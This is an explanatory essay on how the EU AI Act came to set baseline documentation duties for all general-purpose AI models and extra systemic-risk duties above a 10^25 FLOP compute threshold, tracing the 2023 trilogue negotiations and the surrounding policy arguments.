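# Tiered Regulation of Foundation Models: Duties for All Models and Extra Duties for Models with Systemic Risk

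## What are foundation models, and why did they not fit the first draft of the AI Act?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it regulates AI according to its use, with stricter rules for a system that screens job applicants than for one that filters spam. A separate part has two tiers of rules for the large general-purpose models on which many different products run. Every provider of such a model (the company or body that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market) must provide some documentation. Providers of the few models that the law treats as posing "systemic risk" also have heavier duties. The first draft, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, had neither tier because it sorted AI by purpose, and these models have no single purpose.

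### One model, many products

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that others can then adapt to many tasks. The best-known kind is the large language models behind today's chatbots. Training repeatedly adjusts a language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet. The trained model can translate, write code, summarise a contract and answer questions, though nobody built it for any one of those tasks. Developers mostly trained older AI systems for a single task, such as sorting photographs.

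A foundation model is separate from the applications that people see. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, is an application that ran on the model GPT-3.5 at launch. Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* compares the model to rails on which applications run. OpenAI also sells other companies access to its models through a programming interface, so a firm can build on the later GPT-4 without holding a copy of it.

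Lawyers call the resulting line of companies the AI value chain. *A law for foundation models*, a 2023 essay on the AI policy site of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), gives a hypothetical example. OpenAI trains GPT-4. A European software company, the downstream provider, combines it with components from other suppliers to make a recruitment tool, which a city buys to process job applications. Defects can pass from one company to the next and reach the applicant. According to the essay, OpenAI knew that GPT-4's training data had language biases, since over 60% of websites are in English. If the recruitment tool misjudged applications in Portuguese as a result, the city would see only the tool's output, and the software company could not change the data GPT-4 was trained on.

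Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a foundation model, is important in what follows. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis from the end of 2023, gives a rough method for estimating training compute, which is to multiply the speed of the computers by the number of seconds they ran. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second for 10^7 seconds (about 116 days) performs 10^22 operations, and a thousand such chips perform 10^25. This total should not be confused with FLOP per second, which measures speed.

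Training compute interests regulators because a developer can estimate it before anyone uses the model, and because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. Using a lot of compute is also expensive, so a company that does it can probably pay for compliance staff. GPT-4, for example, cost more than $100 million to train, according to the OECD essay.

### Sorting by intended use

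The Commission is the EU's executive and the body that proposes its laws. Its proposal of 21 April 2021 followed the EU's product-safety rules, under which the maker of a toaster or a toy checks it against legal requirements, puts a CE mark on it and sells it. For AI, the drafters sorted uses into four groups:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places.
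- **High-risk uses**, which meant AI in products that already needed an outside safety check, plus a list of sensitive uses such as recruitment. Providers had to manage risks, control the quality of training data, write technical documentation, allow for human oversight and meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity.
- **Uses with transparency duties**, such as chatbots, whose users had to learn that they were dealing with a machine.
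- **Everything else**, on which the draft placed no new duties.

The Commission estimated that no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. It was responding to critics who feared that the Act would stifle a young market.

This scheme depended on "intended purpose", the use that the provider names in its instructions and sales material. The purpose decided which group a system belonged to. It also determined what the high-risk duties required, since a provider had to analyse the risks of the intended use and test the system against measures suited to it. A recruitment tool can be tested on how it ranks applicants, but it is hard to say what the equivalent test would be for GPT-4, which a buyer might use for recruitment, poetry or tax advice. So a foundation model fell outside the high-risk group, and even if it had fallen inside, its provider would not have known what to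 test.

The Commission's first draft mentioned model makers only in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's binding articles. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) reproduces the recital, which lists suppliers of "pre-trained models" among the third parties that should cooperate "as appropriate" with those who build on their work. The Commission was thinking mostly of narrow models, and it expected the builder of a high-risk system to get whatever information it needed from suppliers.

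That expectation looks weak when the chain includes GPT-4. The European software company becomes the provider of a high-risk system by giving the model a purpose. It must answer for training data it has never seen, and according to the OECD essay it could be fined up to 4% of worldwide turnover. In theory, the company could use its contract to require OpenAI to supply the missing information. The Parliament doubted that small firms could do so, and warned in its amendments of "take-it-or-leave-it" terms from stronger suppliers.

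Not everyone thought the omission was a mistake. BusinessEurope, the federation of European employers' organisations, objected in its statement on the Council's plans that broad rules for general-purpose AI contradicted the logic of a risk-based law, and it noted that the Commission had left such AI out. It feared that suppliers would stop supplying Europe with general-purpose systems in high-risk fields. The objection has merit because a model on a server harms nobody until someone uses it, and the person who chooses the use usually knows most about the danger. But this reasoning applies much less well to defects that arise in training, which the downstream provider often can neither see nor repair, or to risks such as mass disinformation that do not belong to any one use. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* concludes for similar reasons that rules for models extend the risk-based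 approach rather than abandon it.

### The Council's repair: general-purpose systems in high-risk settings

To become law, a Commission proposal of this kind needs approval from both the Council of the European Union, where ministers of the member states' governments sit, and the directly elected European Parliament. The Council acted first. A different member state chairs it every six months, and successive chairs treated general-purpose AI differently. Slovenia's draft explicitly excluded it, France's included it, and the Czech chair finished the text. The ministers unanimously adopted that text on 6 December 2022, six days after the release of ChatGPT.

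The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) covered "general purpose AI systems", meaning systems, including open-source software, that a provider intends for generally applicable functions such as translation, question answering or image recognition. Article 4b applied to any such system that might be used as a high-risk system or as a component of one. Providers were to read "intended purpose" in the high-risk rules as "possible use", which closed the gap in the 2021 draft with very little new text.

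It left open what providers would actually have to do. The high-risk requirements would not apply directly. The Commission would first adapt them to general-purpose systems in an implementing act, a detailed rule that it adopts under the supervision of member states, within 18 months of the law's entry into force. From then on a provider would have had to:

- check its own system against the adapted requirements, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark;
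- register the system, monitor it after sale and correct any failure to comply;
- keep the technical documentation available to authorities for ten years;
- give downstream providers the information that they needed for their own compliance.

Putting off the details also let the governments avoid a quarrel, since they disagreed more and more about what the rules should be.

Article 4c exempted a provider from these requirements if its instructions explicitly excluded every high-risk use. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* treats the clause as a means of avoiding regulation, and a line in the terms of service is certainly easy to add. However, the exclusion had to be in good faith, and it was invalid if the provider had sufficient reason to think customers might misuse the system. A strict regulator could have denied the exemption to almost any popular model, while a lenient one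 could have granted it so freely that Article 4b had little effect.

### The Parliament's repair: the same duties for every foundation model

The Parliament was slower, so its members had time to react to ChatGPT, which had more than 100 million users by January 2023. The Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

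Where the Council had regulated systems that might end up in high-risk settings, the Parliament regulated the model itself, before anyone built it into a system. Its definition, which Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* quotes, stayed close to one from Stanford University: a model "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. The new Article 28b placed nine duties on the provider of any such model:

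- identify the foreseeable risks that the model posed to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, to the environment, and to democracy and the rule of law, reduce them with the help of independent experts, and document whatever risks remained;
- use only data sets under appropriate data governance;
- design the model for appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (how readily people can correct it), safety and cybersecurity;
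- apply standards that reduce energy use and waste;
- write extensive technical documentation and intelligible instructions for downstream providers;
- set up a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database;
- keep the documentation for ten years;
- for models that generate content, disclose that the content is AI-generated, build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted training data.

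These duties would have applied without an implementing act, and providers could not have avoided them through an exclusion in the instructions. They would also have applied regardless of size. Open Future's *Joint IMCO LIBE report adopted in committee* points out that the Parliament's exemption for open-source components did not cover foundation models, so a volunteer project that published a small model would have had the same risk management duties as OpenAI.

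*A law for foundation models* supports Article 28b in general but criticises it on this point. It describes the article as the product of a first brainstorming at the end of the Parliament's negotiations, short on detail and dependent on standards that did not yet exist. It argues that uniform duties would have strengthened OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which had the staff and money to comply quickly. The essay proposes that the Commission instead draw up a list of "systemic foundation models" and apply Article 28b only to those. This approach follows the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which puts extra duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The possible criteria include the money invested in a model, its capabilities, its number of downloads and the compute used to train it. The complaint about burden is persuasive for small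 developers. It is harder to say whether any of those criteria would identify the dangerous models, and the essay admits that nobody had yet established suitable benchmarks.

### How a trilogue works, and the rule that came out of it

The Council and the Parliament now had different texts, and both must adopt the same one for it to become law. They settle such differences in a trilogue, a series of closed negotiations between teams from the two bodies, with the Commission taking part. A Council note of July 2023 shows how this worked for the AI Act. Officials go through a table with four columns: the Commission's proposal, the Parliament's position, the Council's position and a draft agreement. They mark a row green once it is settled and yellow when it awaits a final check. Politicians take the disputes that officials cannot resolve. Before conceding anything outside the Council's agreed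 position, the member state chairing the Council asks the member states' ambassadors in Brussels how far it may go. Once the teams reach a deal, the Parliament and the Council each vote on it.

The first political meeting took place on 14 June 2023, immediately after the Parliament's vote. By July, officials had bracketed the passages that depended on the question of foundation models, which stayed open until December. Still, the Council's chair observed in a Council of the European Union note of November 2023 that the two positions seemed to share the same concerns, although they addressed different parts of the value chain.

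The law that the Parliament approved in March 2024 replaces the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", meaning a model that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. Article 53 sets baseline duties for every provider of such a model, who must keep technical documentation, inform downstream providers, maintain a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds systemic-risk duties for an upper tier of models. CMS's *General purpose AI models and measures in support of innovation* (2024) lists these as evaluating the model, including by adversarial testing, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and ensuring adequate cybersecurity. A model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the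 most advanced general-purpose models. Article 51 presumes that a model has them when its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider can still argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model for the upper tier even if it falls below this threshold.

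## How did the negotiators arrive at two tiers?

Neither the Council's text nor the Parliament's had an upper tier for the most capable models. The idea entered the trilogue in October 2023, and the two institutions agreed on it in early December, after France, Germany and Italy had tried to stop it. The Council has since released notes that its chair sent to the ambassadors during those weeks, so anyone can compare the drafts. Accounts of what people said inside the meetings come mostly from journalists with sources there, and these accounts are incomplete.

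### October: a spoken suggestion and a first sketch

At their third political trilogue, in Strasbourg on 2 and 3 October, the negotiators failed to settle which uses of AI should count as high-risk. The Commission also suggested orally that they work on a two-tier compromise for foundation models, according to Open Future's *Commission proposes a "two tier compromise solution" for foundation models* (2023), relaying a report by the French news service Contexte. Providers of foundation models would follow good practices such as documentation, checks on sources and testing. Where a model or system had a significant impact, they would have further duties, such as evaluation or red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. One source told Contexte that the dividing line was still unclear, and another said that size might be a criterion.

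The idea of two tiers had already been proposed in some form. *A law for foundation models* had suggested a list of "systemic" models, and Open Future saw a resemblance between the two-tier approach and its own July policy paper. It is unclear whether the Commission drew on either. The Commission's proposals to the negotiators were still unpublished in January 2024, when *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* appeared.

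People familiar with the talks soon told Bloomberg, in an article carried by Gulf News, that negotiators from all three institutions backed extra constraints on the biggest AI systems but wanted to avoid overburdening start-ups. The understanding was preliminary, and nobody had yet written it into a draft.

Spain, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2023, set out the idea for the member states' ambassadors on 17 October in the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023). The note's second annex describes "landing zones", meaning possible compromises, without legal wording. Spain sketched three categories.

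The first category covered all foundation models. Before release, a provider would document the model and its training, including the results of its own red-teaming, and evaluate the model with standardised protocols. After release, it would give downstream providers information and let them test the model.

The second was "very capable" foundation models, whose capabilities "go beyond the current state-of-the-art" and which people may not yet fully understand. Their providers would also have to:

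- submit the model regularly to outside red-testers whom a new AI Office had vetted, and send the Office the results;
- run a system for assessing and reducing risks, including systemic ones;
- accept regular compliance checks by independent auditors or researchers.

Spain conceded that no tools yet existed for predicting or measuring such capabilities, so it proposed training compute as a stand-in. It gave no number for the threshold, but wanted it to match the most powerful models expected in 2024 and 2025, so that it would cover the leading models once the Act was in force. A provider whose model reached the threshold would have to notify the Office but could argue that the model was not "very capable", and the Office could add a model below the threshold in exceptional cases. Most of this mechanism became law. Spain also suggested two other measures, the amount of training data and the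 number of high-risk applications that companies had built on a model.

The third category covered products, meaning general-purpose AI systems used "at scale", such as a popular chatbot built on a foundation model. A system would qualify once it had 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users in the EU. Both figures were in square brackets, which mark points still undecided, and the second matches the threshold in the Digital Services Act. Providers of these systems would need outside red-teaming and a risk-mitigation system, because wide adoption might raise the risks even if the underlying model was unremarkable.

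Google (2023) asked the negotiators to drop this third category. It argued that the category overlapped with the rest of the Act, especially the rules for very capable models, and that thresholds based on compute, training data or user numbers were unsuitable. For the most advanced models, it preferred a code of practice written by the Commission with industry and AI experts. Google had an interest in the outcome, since a company with both a leading model and a popular product could have fallen into two categories.

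The fourth trilogue followed on 24 October. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) reports that the Parliament gave up its plan for uniform rules on all foundation models and accepted stricter duties for the most powerful ones. But a Council of the European Union note of 24 November records that the negotiators only explored possible compromises on foundation models and agreed on nothing. Both accounts can be true if the negotiators favoured the same direction but had not agreed on a text. Spain had asked the other governments only for early feedback on its sketch and planned to request a formal mandate before the December trilogue. So the October consensus was among the negotiators, and the governments had not yet committed to it.

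### November: the first draft and the breakdown

Spain produced a draft on 5 November. According to Taylor Wessing, it would give all providers of foundation models transparency duties, such as documenting a model's performance and limits and proving compliance with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would have further duties, including registering those models.

Two days later Spain proposed a system of supervision. According to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), the Commission alone would investigate and enforce certain duties, on its own initiative or after a complaint, and could require a provider to give it access to a model. For "high-impact" models, the new name for the upper category, the Commission would have to use adversarial evaluations.

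The Parliament's two lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, wanted firm numbers for deciding which models were "high-impact". Their draft reply to Spain set out four preliminary criteria with fixed thresholds, according to *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria*, in which the privacy association IAPP summarises reporting by the news site Euractiv without listing the criteria. Negotiators expected to discuss them at a political meeting on 9 November.

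The talks broke down on 10 November. The main obstacle was now inside the Council, on whose behalf Spain was negotiating. Ahead of a further technical meeting on 14 November, Agence Europe's *'AI Act', co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* reported that several member states, including France and Germany, opposed Spain's plan for stricter rules on high-impact models.

### "Mandatory self-regulation"

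France and Germany, together with Italy, set out their alternative in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). The paper is a "non-paper", the Brussels term for an informal, non-binding document. The three governments circulated it on 18 November, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

They mainly argued that the Act should regulate "the application of AI and not the technology as such", because the risks lie in the application. They could therefore accept rules for general-purpose AI systems, the finished products. For the underlying models, they opposed "un-tested norms" and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", which could follow the principles from the G7's Hiroshima process. They rejected a two-tier approach in one sentence and gave no separate reason.

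The mandatory part was a model card, a short document describing the model that every developer of a foundation model would have to publish. It would contain the information needed to understand how the model worked, what it could do and what its limits were. The three governments gave examples from existing industry practice: the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming for security. A governance body could write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report a developer that broke the code, and the authority would make suspected violations public.

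The plan included no sanctions at first. After a fixed observation period, the EU could set up a system of sanctions if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency requirements and failed to correct the breaches, but only after an analysis of the failures and an impact assessment. So although model cards were to be mandatory, a developer that published a poor one, or none, would initially have risked only bad publicity. Like the Parliament's June text, the plan treated all foundation models alike, but its duties were far lighter.

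German officials defended the paper on economic grounds. Digital minister Volker Wissing told Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications, not the technology, "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide", according to Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Franziska Brantner, a state secretary in the economy ministry, spoke of balancing opportunities against risks in a field not yet defined technically or legally.

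The French start-up Mistral, which develops language models, led a concerted push to exempt foundation models entirely, according to a TechCrunch article that AIPressRoom reposted. Aleph Alpha, a German developer of language models, had joined an industry association in publishing the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement on Spain's three categories, on the day of the October trilogue.

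It is harder to establish how far the companies shaped the governments' position. The three governments wanted "European players" to emerge, which fits the companies' interests, but their paper names no company and proposes a compulsory model card, whereas Mistral reportedly sought a full exemption. Concern for Mistral and Aleph Alpha also does not easily explain opposition to the upper tier. Taylor Wessing expected the stricter duties to fall mainly on non-European providers, so the two firms would at first have had only the baseline duties. They may have objected to those, or to the stricter duties they would face if they grew.

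The paper put the whole Act at risk. On 21 November, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) predicted that statutory rules for foundation models would not win a qualified majority in the Council. Such a majority requires at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy have nearly half of that population and needed only one more government to block a text. The Parliament, however, would not accept the three governments' plan. A meeting of the members who followed the Act for their political groups, planned for 20 November, did not take place.

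### Codes of practice as the way out

The Commission had already circulated a compromise on Sunday 19 November, a day after the three governments' paper. Technology's Legal Edge (2023), a law firm's blog, attributes the haste to the risk that the dispute would derail the entire Act. The compromise kept the tiers, used the term "general-purpose AI models", which ended up in the law, and introduced codes of practice for models with systemic risks. The three governments had wanted a code of conduct to replace legal duties. In the drafts that followed, a provider could instead use a code to show that it had met those duties.

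The deadlock continued, and another technical meeting on 27 November brought no progress, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The next day a group of AI experts warned the German government in a letter that people would regard an Act without foundation models as "a historic failure"; Bareis quotes the letter in an essay on lobbying over the Act. On 1 December researchers at Stanford University proposed a compromise in which commercial providers and other well-resourced developers would register their models in a public EU database and publish a transparency report, with exemptions for students, hobbyists and non-commercial academic groups (Stanford CRFM, 2023).

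Meanwhile, Spain had written a new text, which it sent to the ambassadors on 28 November. In this second Council of the European Union note, Spain said the proposal merged elements of the two institutions' positions and took account of "most recent feedback from the delegations". It did not mention the paper by France, Germany and Italy, but stressed that the provisions contained "only very limited obligations" and relied on codes of practice.

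Here the three categories from October became two. The separate category for systems used at scale disappeared, as did the figure of 45 million end users. The category's figure of 10,000 business users became a second way for a model to enter the upper tier, alongside a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A model that passed either threshold would count as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" unless its provider could show that, exceptionally, it posed no such risk.

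The description of the upper tier also changed. In October Spain had wanted the tier to cover models that went beyond the state of the art. Now "high-impact capabilities" meant capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, so a model could qualify without surpassing them.

Every provider of a general-purpose model would have to evaluate the model, keep technical documentation, inform downstream providers, respect copyright, publish a summary of the training content and make AI-generated output detectable. Providers in the upper tier would also have to help draw up the codes of practice, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The October requirements for vetted outside red-testers and regular audits were gone.

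Spain also asked the ambassadors, for their meeting on 1 December, whether the codes for the upper tier could cover measurements of energy consumption and whether the governments could accept an exemption for open-source models that posed no systemic risk.

### The deal of 6 to 8 December

The fifth and last political trilogue began on 6 December. The negotiators started with foundation models and governance, and IAPP reports that they needed more than 22 hours to agree on the rules for general-purpose AI. They spent the second session on national security and police use of AI, and reached a deal on the whole Act late on 8 December. Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge, put the total at 37 hours in a statement that evening, *The European AI Act is here!* (2023).

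By 7 December, journalists had a leaked compromise on general-purpose models. It kept the two tiers and automatically placed models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in the upper one, according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). Mistral's push for a full exemption had failed, but Reuters' *EU's AI Act could exclude open-source models from regulation* (2023) reported that the Act might spare open-source developers the strict rules.

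Early accounts disagreed on how far the open-source exemption went. Deutsch (2023) reported in *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT* that providers of free and open-source models would be exempt from the basic transparency requirements. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, which analyses the leaked text, gives a more exact account, in which such providers would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, and the exemption would not apply to models with systemic risk. The final law contains this narrower exemption.

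The Parliament's Article 28b had already put risk-reduction and cybersecurity duties on every provider, so the deal's upper tier mainly added a duty to report serious incidents and an explicit demand for adversarial testing. *EU reaches deal on AI Act* (2023), by the law firm Bird & Bird, therefore overstates the change for developers such as OpenAI when it calls the upper tier a "significant tightening" of the Parliament's position. It is right that the baseline became less strict, and smaller developers gained much more from the deal because they no longer had to manage risks at all under this part of the Act.

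The negotiators had agreed on principles and some of the wording, and officials worked on the text into the new year. The public first saw a nearly complete version in late January 2024, through a leak that Frank and von Imhoff (2024) describe in *Five takeaways on general purpose AI from the leaked AI Act*.

### What changed after 28 November

Spain's text of 28 November is close in structure to the adopted law and shares much of its wording. Five differences affect how the tiers work.

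| Subject | Text of 28 November 2023 | Law as adopted | Reason on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute that triggers the presumption | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^25 FLOP | None found; negotiators discussed values from 10^21 to 10^26 |
| 10,000 registered business users in the EU | A route of its own into the upper tier | One criterion in Annex XIII, which guides Commission designations | None found |
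| Model evaluation | Duty for all general-purpose models | Duty for the upper tier only | None found |
| Machine-readable marking of AI output | Duty for providers of general-purpose models | Duty for providers of AI systems that generate content | None found |
| Who may change the thresholds | The Commission, by implementing act | The Commission, by delegated act | Spain expected to make concessions to the Parliament on acts of this kind |

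The compute threshold fell from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP in nine days at most. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces the idea of an exact threshold to a research paper of July 2023 that offered 10^26 FLOP as an example of a simple rule. Spain's October sketch had also been aimed at models that did not yet exist, but 10^25 covered models already in use. Bird & Bird thought that the new threshold covered GPT-4 and possibly Google's Gemini, and it asked whether the negotiators had meant to favour smaller European models such as those of Aleph Alpha and Mistral. That aim cannot explain the change, because the higher threshold would also have spared the European models, and probably GPT-4. More likely, the negotiators wanted a number that fitted their new definition. It would have been strange to create an upper tier for models that match the most advanced ones and then leave it empty.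 This is an inference, because the reports on the leaked compromise give no reason for the new figure.

Negotiators also demoted the business-user trigger between 28 November and 7 December. In the compromise that Open Future describes, the number of business users had moved to a new annex of criteria, alongside the number of parameters, for the AI Office to weigh when it designated a model. A modest model with many corporate customers would therefore no longer enter the upper tier automatically. This partly met Google's October request, but nothing on record links the two. Part of the older idea remains in the law's explanatory recitals. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), which concerns the Code of Practice, quotes recital 111, which treats wide reach in the EU's internal market as an alternative to high-impact capabilities.

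Model evaluation moved to the upper tier during the same days. Every provider must still include its evaluation results in its technical documentation, but small providers have no separate duty to test with standardised protocols. The change suited the governments that wanted lighter rules for most developers. They may well have asked for it, but no document confirms this.

In October Spain placed the duty to mark AI output on the providers of AI systems. The text of 28 November moved it to the providers of models, and the adopted law returned it to the providers of systems, in Article 50, outside the chapter on general-purpose models. It is unclear when the duty moved back. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* mentions no marking duty among the baseline duties in the compromise of 7 December. Bird & Bird still listed watermarking among them after the deal, but warned that its sources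 conflicted.

The power to change the thresholds has the best-documented history. When the Commission adopts an implementing act, a committee of member-state representatives votes on the draft. A delegated act needs no such vote, but the Parliament or the Council can veto it. Spain told the ambassadors on 28 November that it intended to insist on implementing acts, since these involve the member states more. It expected to have to make some concessions to the Parliament, so it asked the ambassadors in which of six disputed cases they could accept delegated acts. It did not single out the thresholds in that passage. By 7 December, the compromise provided for delegated acts for the thresholds, so the Parliament can veto any change the Commission makes to the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

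## Why separate documentation duties from systemic-risk duties?

Much of the published reasoning about the two tiers comes from researchers, companies and campaign groups that were trying to influence the trilogue, and many of them had a stake in the result. They agreed on more than the breakdown in talks in November 2023 suggests. Apart from Mistral, hardly anyone opposed requiring some documentation for every model. The dispute was over whether the Act should also require model developers to test their models and mitigate risks, and if so, which developers.

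### Documentation for every model

One reason to require documentation is to help companies such as the recruitment-software firm in the OECD essay, which cannot show that its tool meets the high-risk requirements without information that only OpenAI has.

This argument persuaded groups that opposed stricter rules. The European Round Table for Industry (2023), a forum of 60 heads of large industrial companies, told the Commission that heavier duties for foundation models would contradict the Act's risk-based approach. In the same letter, it asked that model providers be required to give downstream firms information on training data, model parameters and evaluation tests. The German AI Association (2023), whose members include model developers, took a similar position. It explained that a company using a poorly documented model in a high-risk field faces a liability it cannot manage. The company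 may then avoid the technology or buy from a developer rich enough to promise to cover its customers' legal losses, so secrecy about models could strengthen the largest developers.

The same association worried about trade secrets, the main objection to a legal duty. If a customer needs information, the two companies could agree in a contract on what to share and keep the rest confidential. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) answered that model providers often have far more bargaining power than their customers and can shape the contract to suit themselves.

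Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, offers a more principled reply, which is to divide duties according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. The developer controls the architecture and the training data and can foresee general dangers, such as a model's tendency to produce disinformation. A hospital or a bank controls who uses the tool and whether a person checks its output. On this view, each should answer for what it controls, and the developer must pass on information that the others cannot get themselves.

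Early evidence suggests that companies building on a general-purpose model may not get all the information they need from its developer. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank. They imagined a recruitment system in which another company's general-purpose model reads CVs and job descriptions, scores the applicants and helps to draw up a shortlist. They turned the Act's high-risk requirements into a checklist of questions for the system's builder, then looked at what the Act and the Code of Practice would lead the model's developer to supply. They found gaps, which they warn could keep the builder from gathering the evidence it needs to prove compliance. Their scenario is simplified, and the high-risk requirements will not apply until 2027 and 2028, so no company has yet had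 to fill these gaps in practice.

A second study, *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026), searched Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models. The search covered more than 4.2 million descriptive pages, a million discussions and 73 million records of changes, up to a month after fines for model providers became possible. Only about 1,500 items mentioned the Act. The statements about compliance mostly assigned responsibility, sometimes to the user, and seldom explained how anyone had complied.

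This is weak evidence of how well models are documented, because a page can describe a model well without naming the Act. An earlier study that Mojica-Hanke and colleagues review provides more direct evidence. Its researchers scored 100 model pages against the documentation the Act will require for high-risk systems. The pages usually included technical details but largely lacked information on safety and interpretability.

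The Act's open-source exemption is hard to reconcile with the argument for documentation, because it removes the duty to inform downstream providers. A company that downloads a model can inspect its parameters but can learn little from them about the training data, and the public summary of training content may not be detailed enough to help.

### Stanford's two lists

Shortly before the final trilogue, Stanford CRFM published the most detailed public proposal for splitting the duties. The researchers presented it as a possible compromise between the negotiators and said it was not their ideal regulation.

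They gave five reasons for limiting the lower tier to transparency. The Parliament, Spain and the three dissenting governments all accepted transparency in some form. The centre's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose, had found "pervasive opacity". In earlier digital products, secrecy had hidden harms such as interfaces designed to mislead users. Transparency also suited a law based on product safety, and companies building on the models needed the information.

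The researchers then "informally" estimated how much technical work each item would add to what most developers already did for themselves or their clients.

| Lower-tier duty | Estimated extra cost |
|---|---|
| State the model's name, its size, and the kinds of input and output it handles | Minimal |
| Report the computing power, hardware and training time | Minimal, since developers track these to price their own computing |
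| Report energy use and emissions, or who runs the hardware and where | Minimal, with possible difficulty over location |
| Describe capabilities, limitations and evaluation results | Minimal, since developers already test models to make business decisions |
| List distribution channels, member states, legal terms, and permitted and prohibited uses and users | Minimal |
| Tell users of a chatbot or similar interface that they are dealing with AI, and which content a machine produced | Minimal, depending on the exact standard |
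| Describe the sources of the training data | Some, including possible legal review |
| Summarise the training data, including its size | Some, likely to fall as tools improve |
| Describe foreseeable risks and mitigations, with reasons for leaving any risk unmitigated | Some |
| Register the model in a public EU database | Dependent on the form; very low if it is digital and needs no approval |

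The researchers acknowledged that their estimate left out the cost of legal staff, that they lacked some of developers' practical knowledge, and that the final cost would depend on how regulators interpreted each duty. The missing legal costs matter most for training data, where disclosure can expose a developer to lawsuits and lawyers may well cost more than engineers. Still, the researchers sensibly put the burden of proof on developers who called compliance expensive, inviting them to name the items that were especially onerous.

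Providers in the upper tier would have all of these duties and would also have to:

- publish the behaviours they permit, restrict and prohibit in the model, its results on risks chosen by the AI Office, and their risk-management policies;
- check data sets for suitability and bias;
- design the model to save energy, and measure what it uses;
- protect the model's parameters, algorithms, servers and data against theft and attack;
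- test the model adversarially and report the results to the AI Office;
- give approved independent auditors enough access to examine the model;
- build in safeguards against output that breaks EU law;
- report harmful incidents to a government platform, and let users and other outsiders do the same.

The researchers said that they could not "confidently price" compliance with this list. They expected it to cost little compared with building and running such models, which is plausible but a guess. They also did not set a threshold, and wanted the AI Office to choose one based on a model's demonstrated impact on society, using measures such as the number of paying customers or of applications built on the model. They admitted that too little information was public to say where the threshold should be.

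The adopted law divides duties similarly but requires much less public disclosure. *Foundation Models and the EU AI Act*, an academic analysis, counts 31 requirements for developers of foundation models in the Act. Of these, 87% are disclosures, but only one requires the developer to disclose anything to the public. The proposal would have put the whole transparency report on the developer's website, where a small customer or a rejected job applicant could read it. The 87% share also indicates that both tiers include disclosure duties, and providers in the upper tier have to report more as well as do more to their models.

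### Testing and risk mitigation for a few

During the negotiations, *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, from the economic think tank Bruegel, gave two reasons for the split. The companies behind systemically important models tend to be larger and can better afford intensive regulation, and a failure by a small firm with few customers will usually do far less damage.

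The Future Society, a non-profit, gave a third reason, arguing that the more general a model's capabilities are, the more severe its risks. Its *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) proposed three tiers on this basis. About ten providers would have had the full set of duties, and about 14, including six from the first group, would have had some of them. More than 400 companies that built generative AI systems on these models would have had fewer still. Bruegel's second reason concerns how many people use a model rather than its capabilities, but in 2023 both reasons applied to roughly the same companies.

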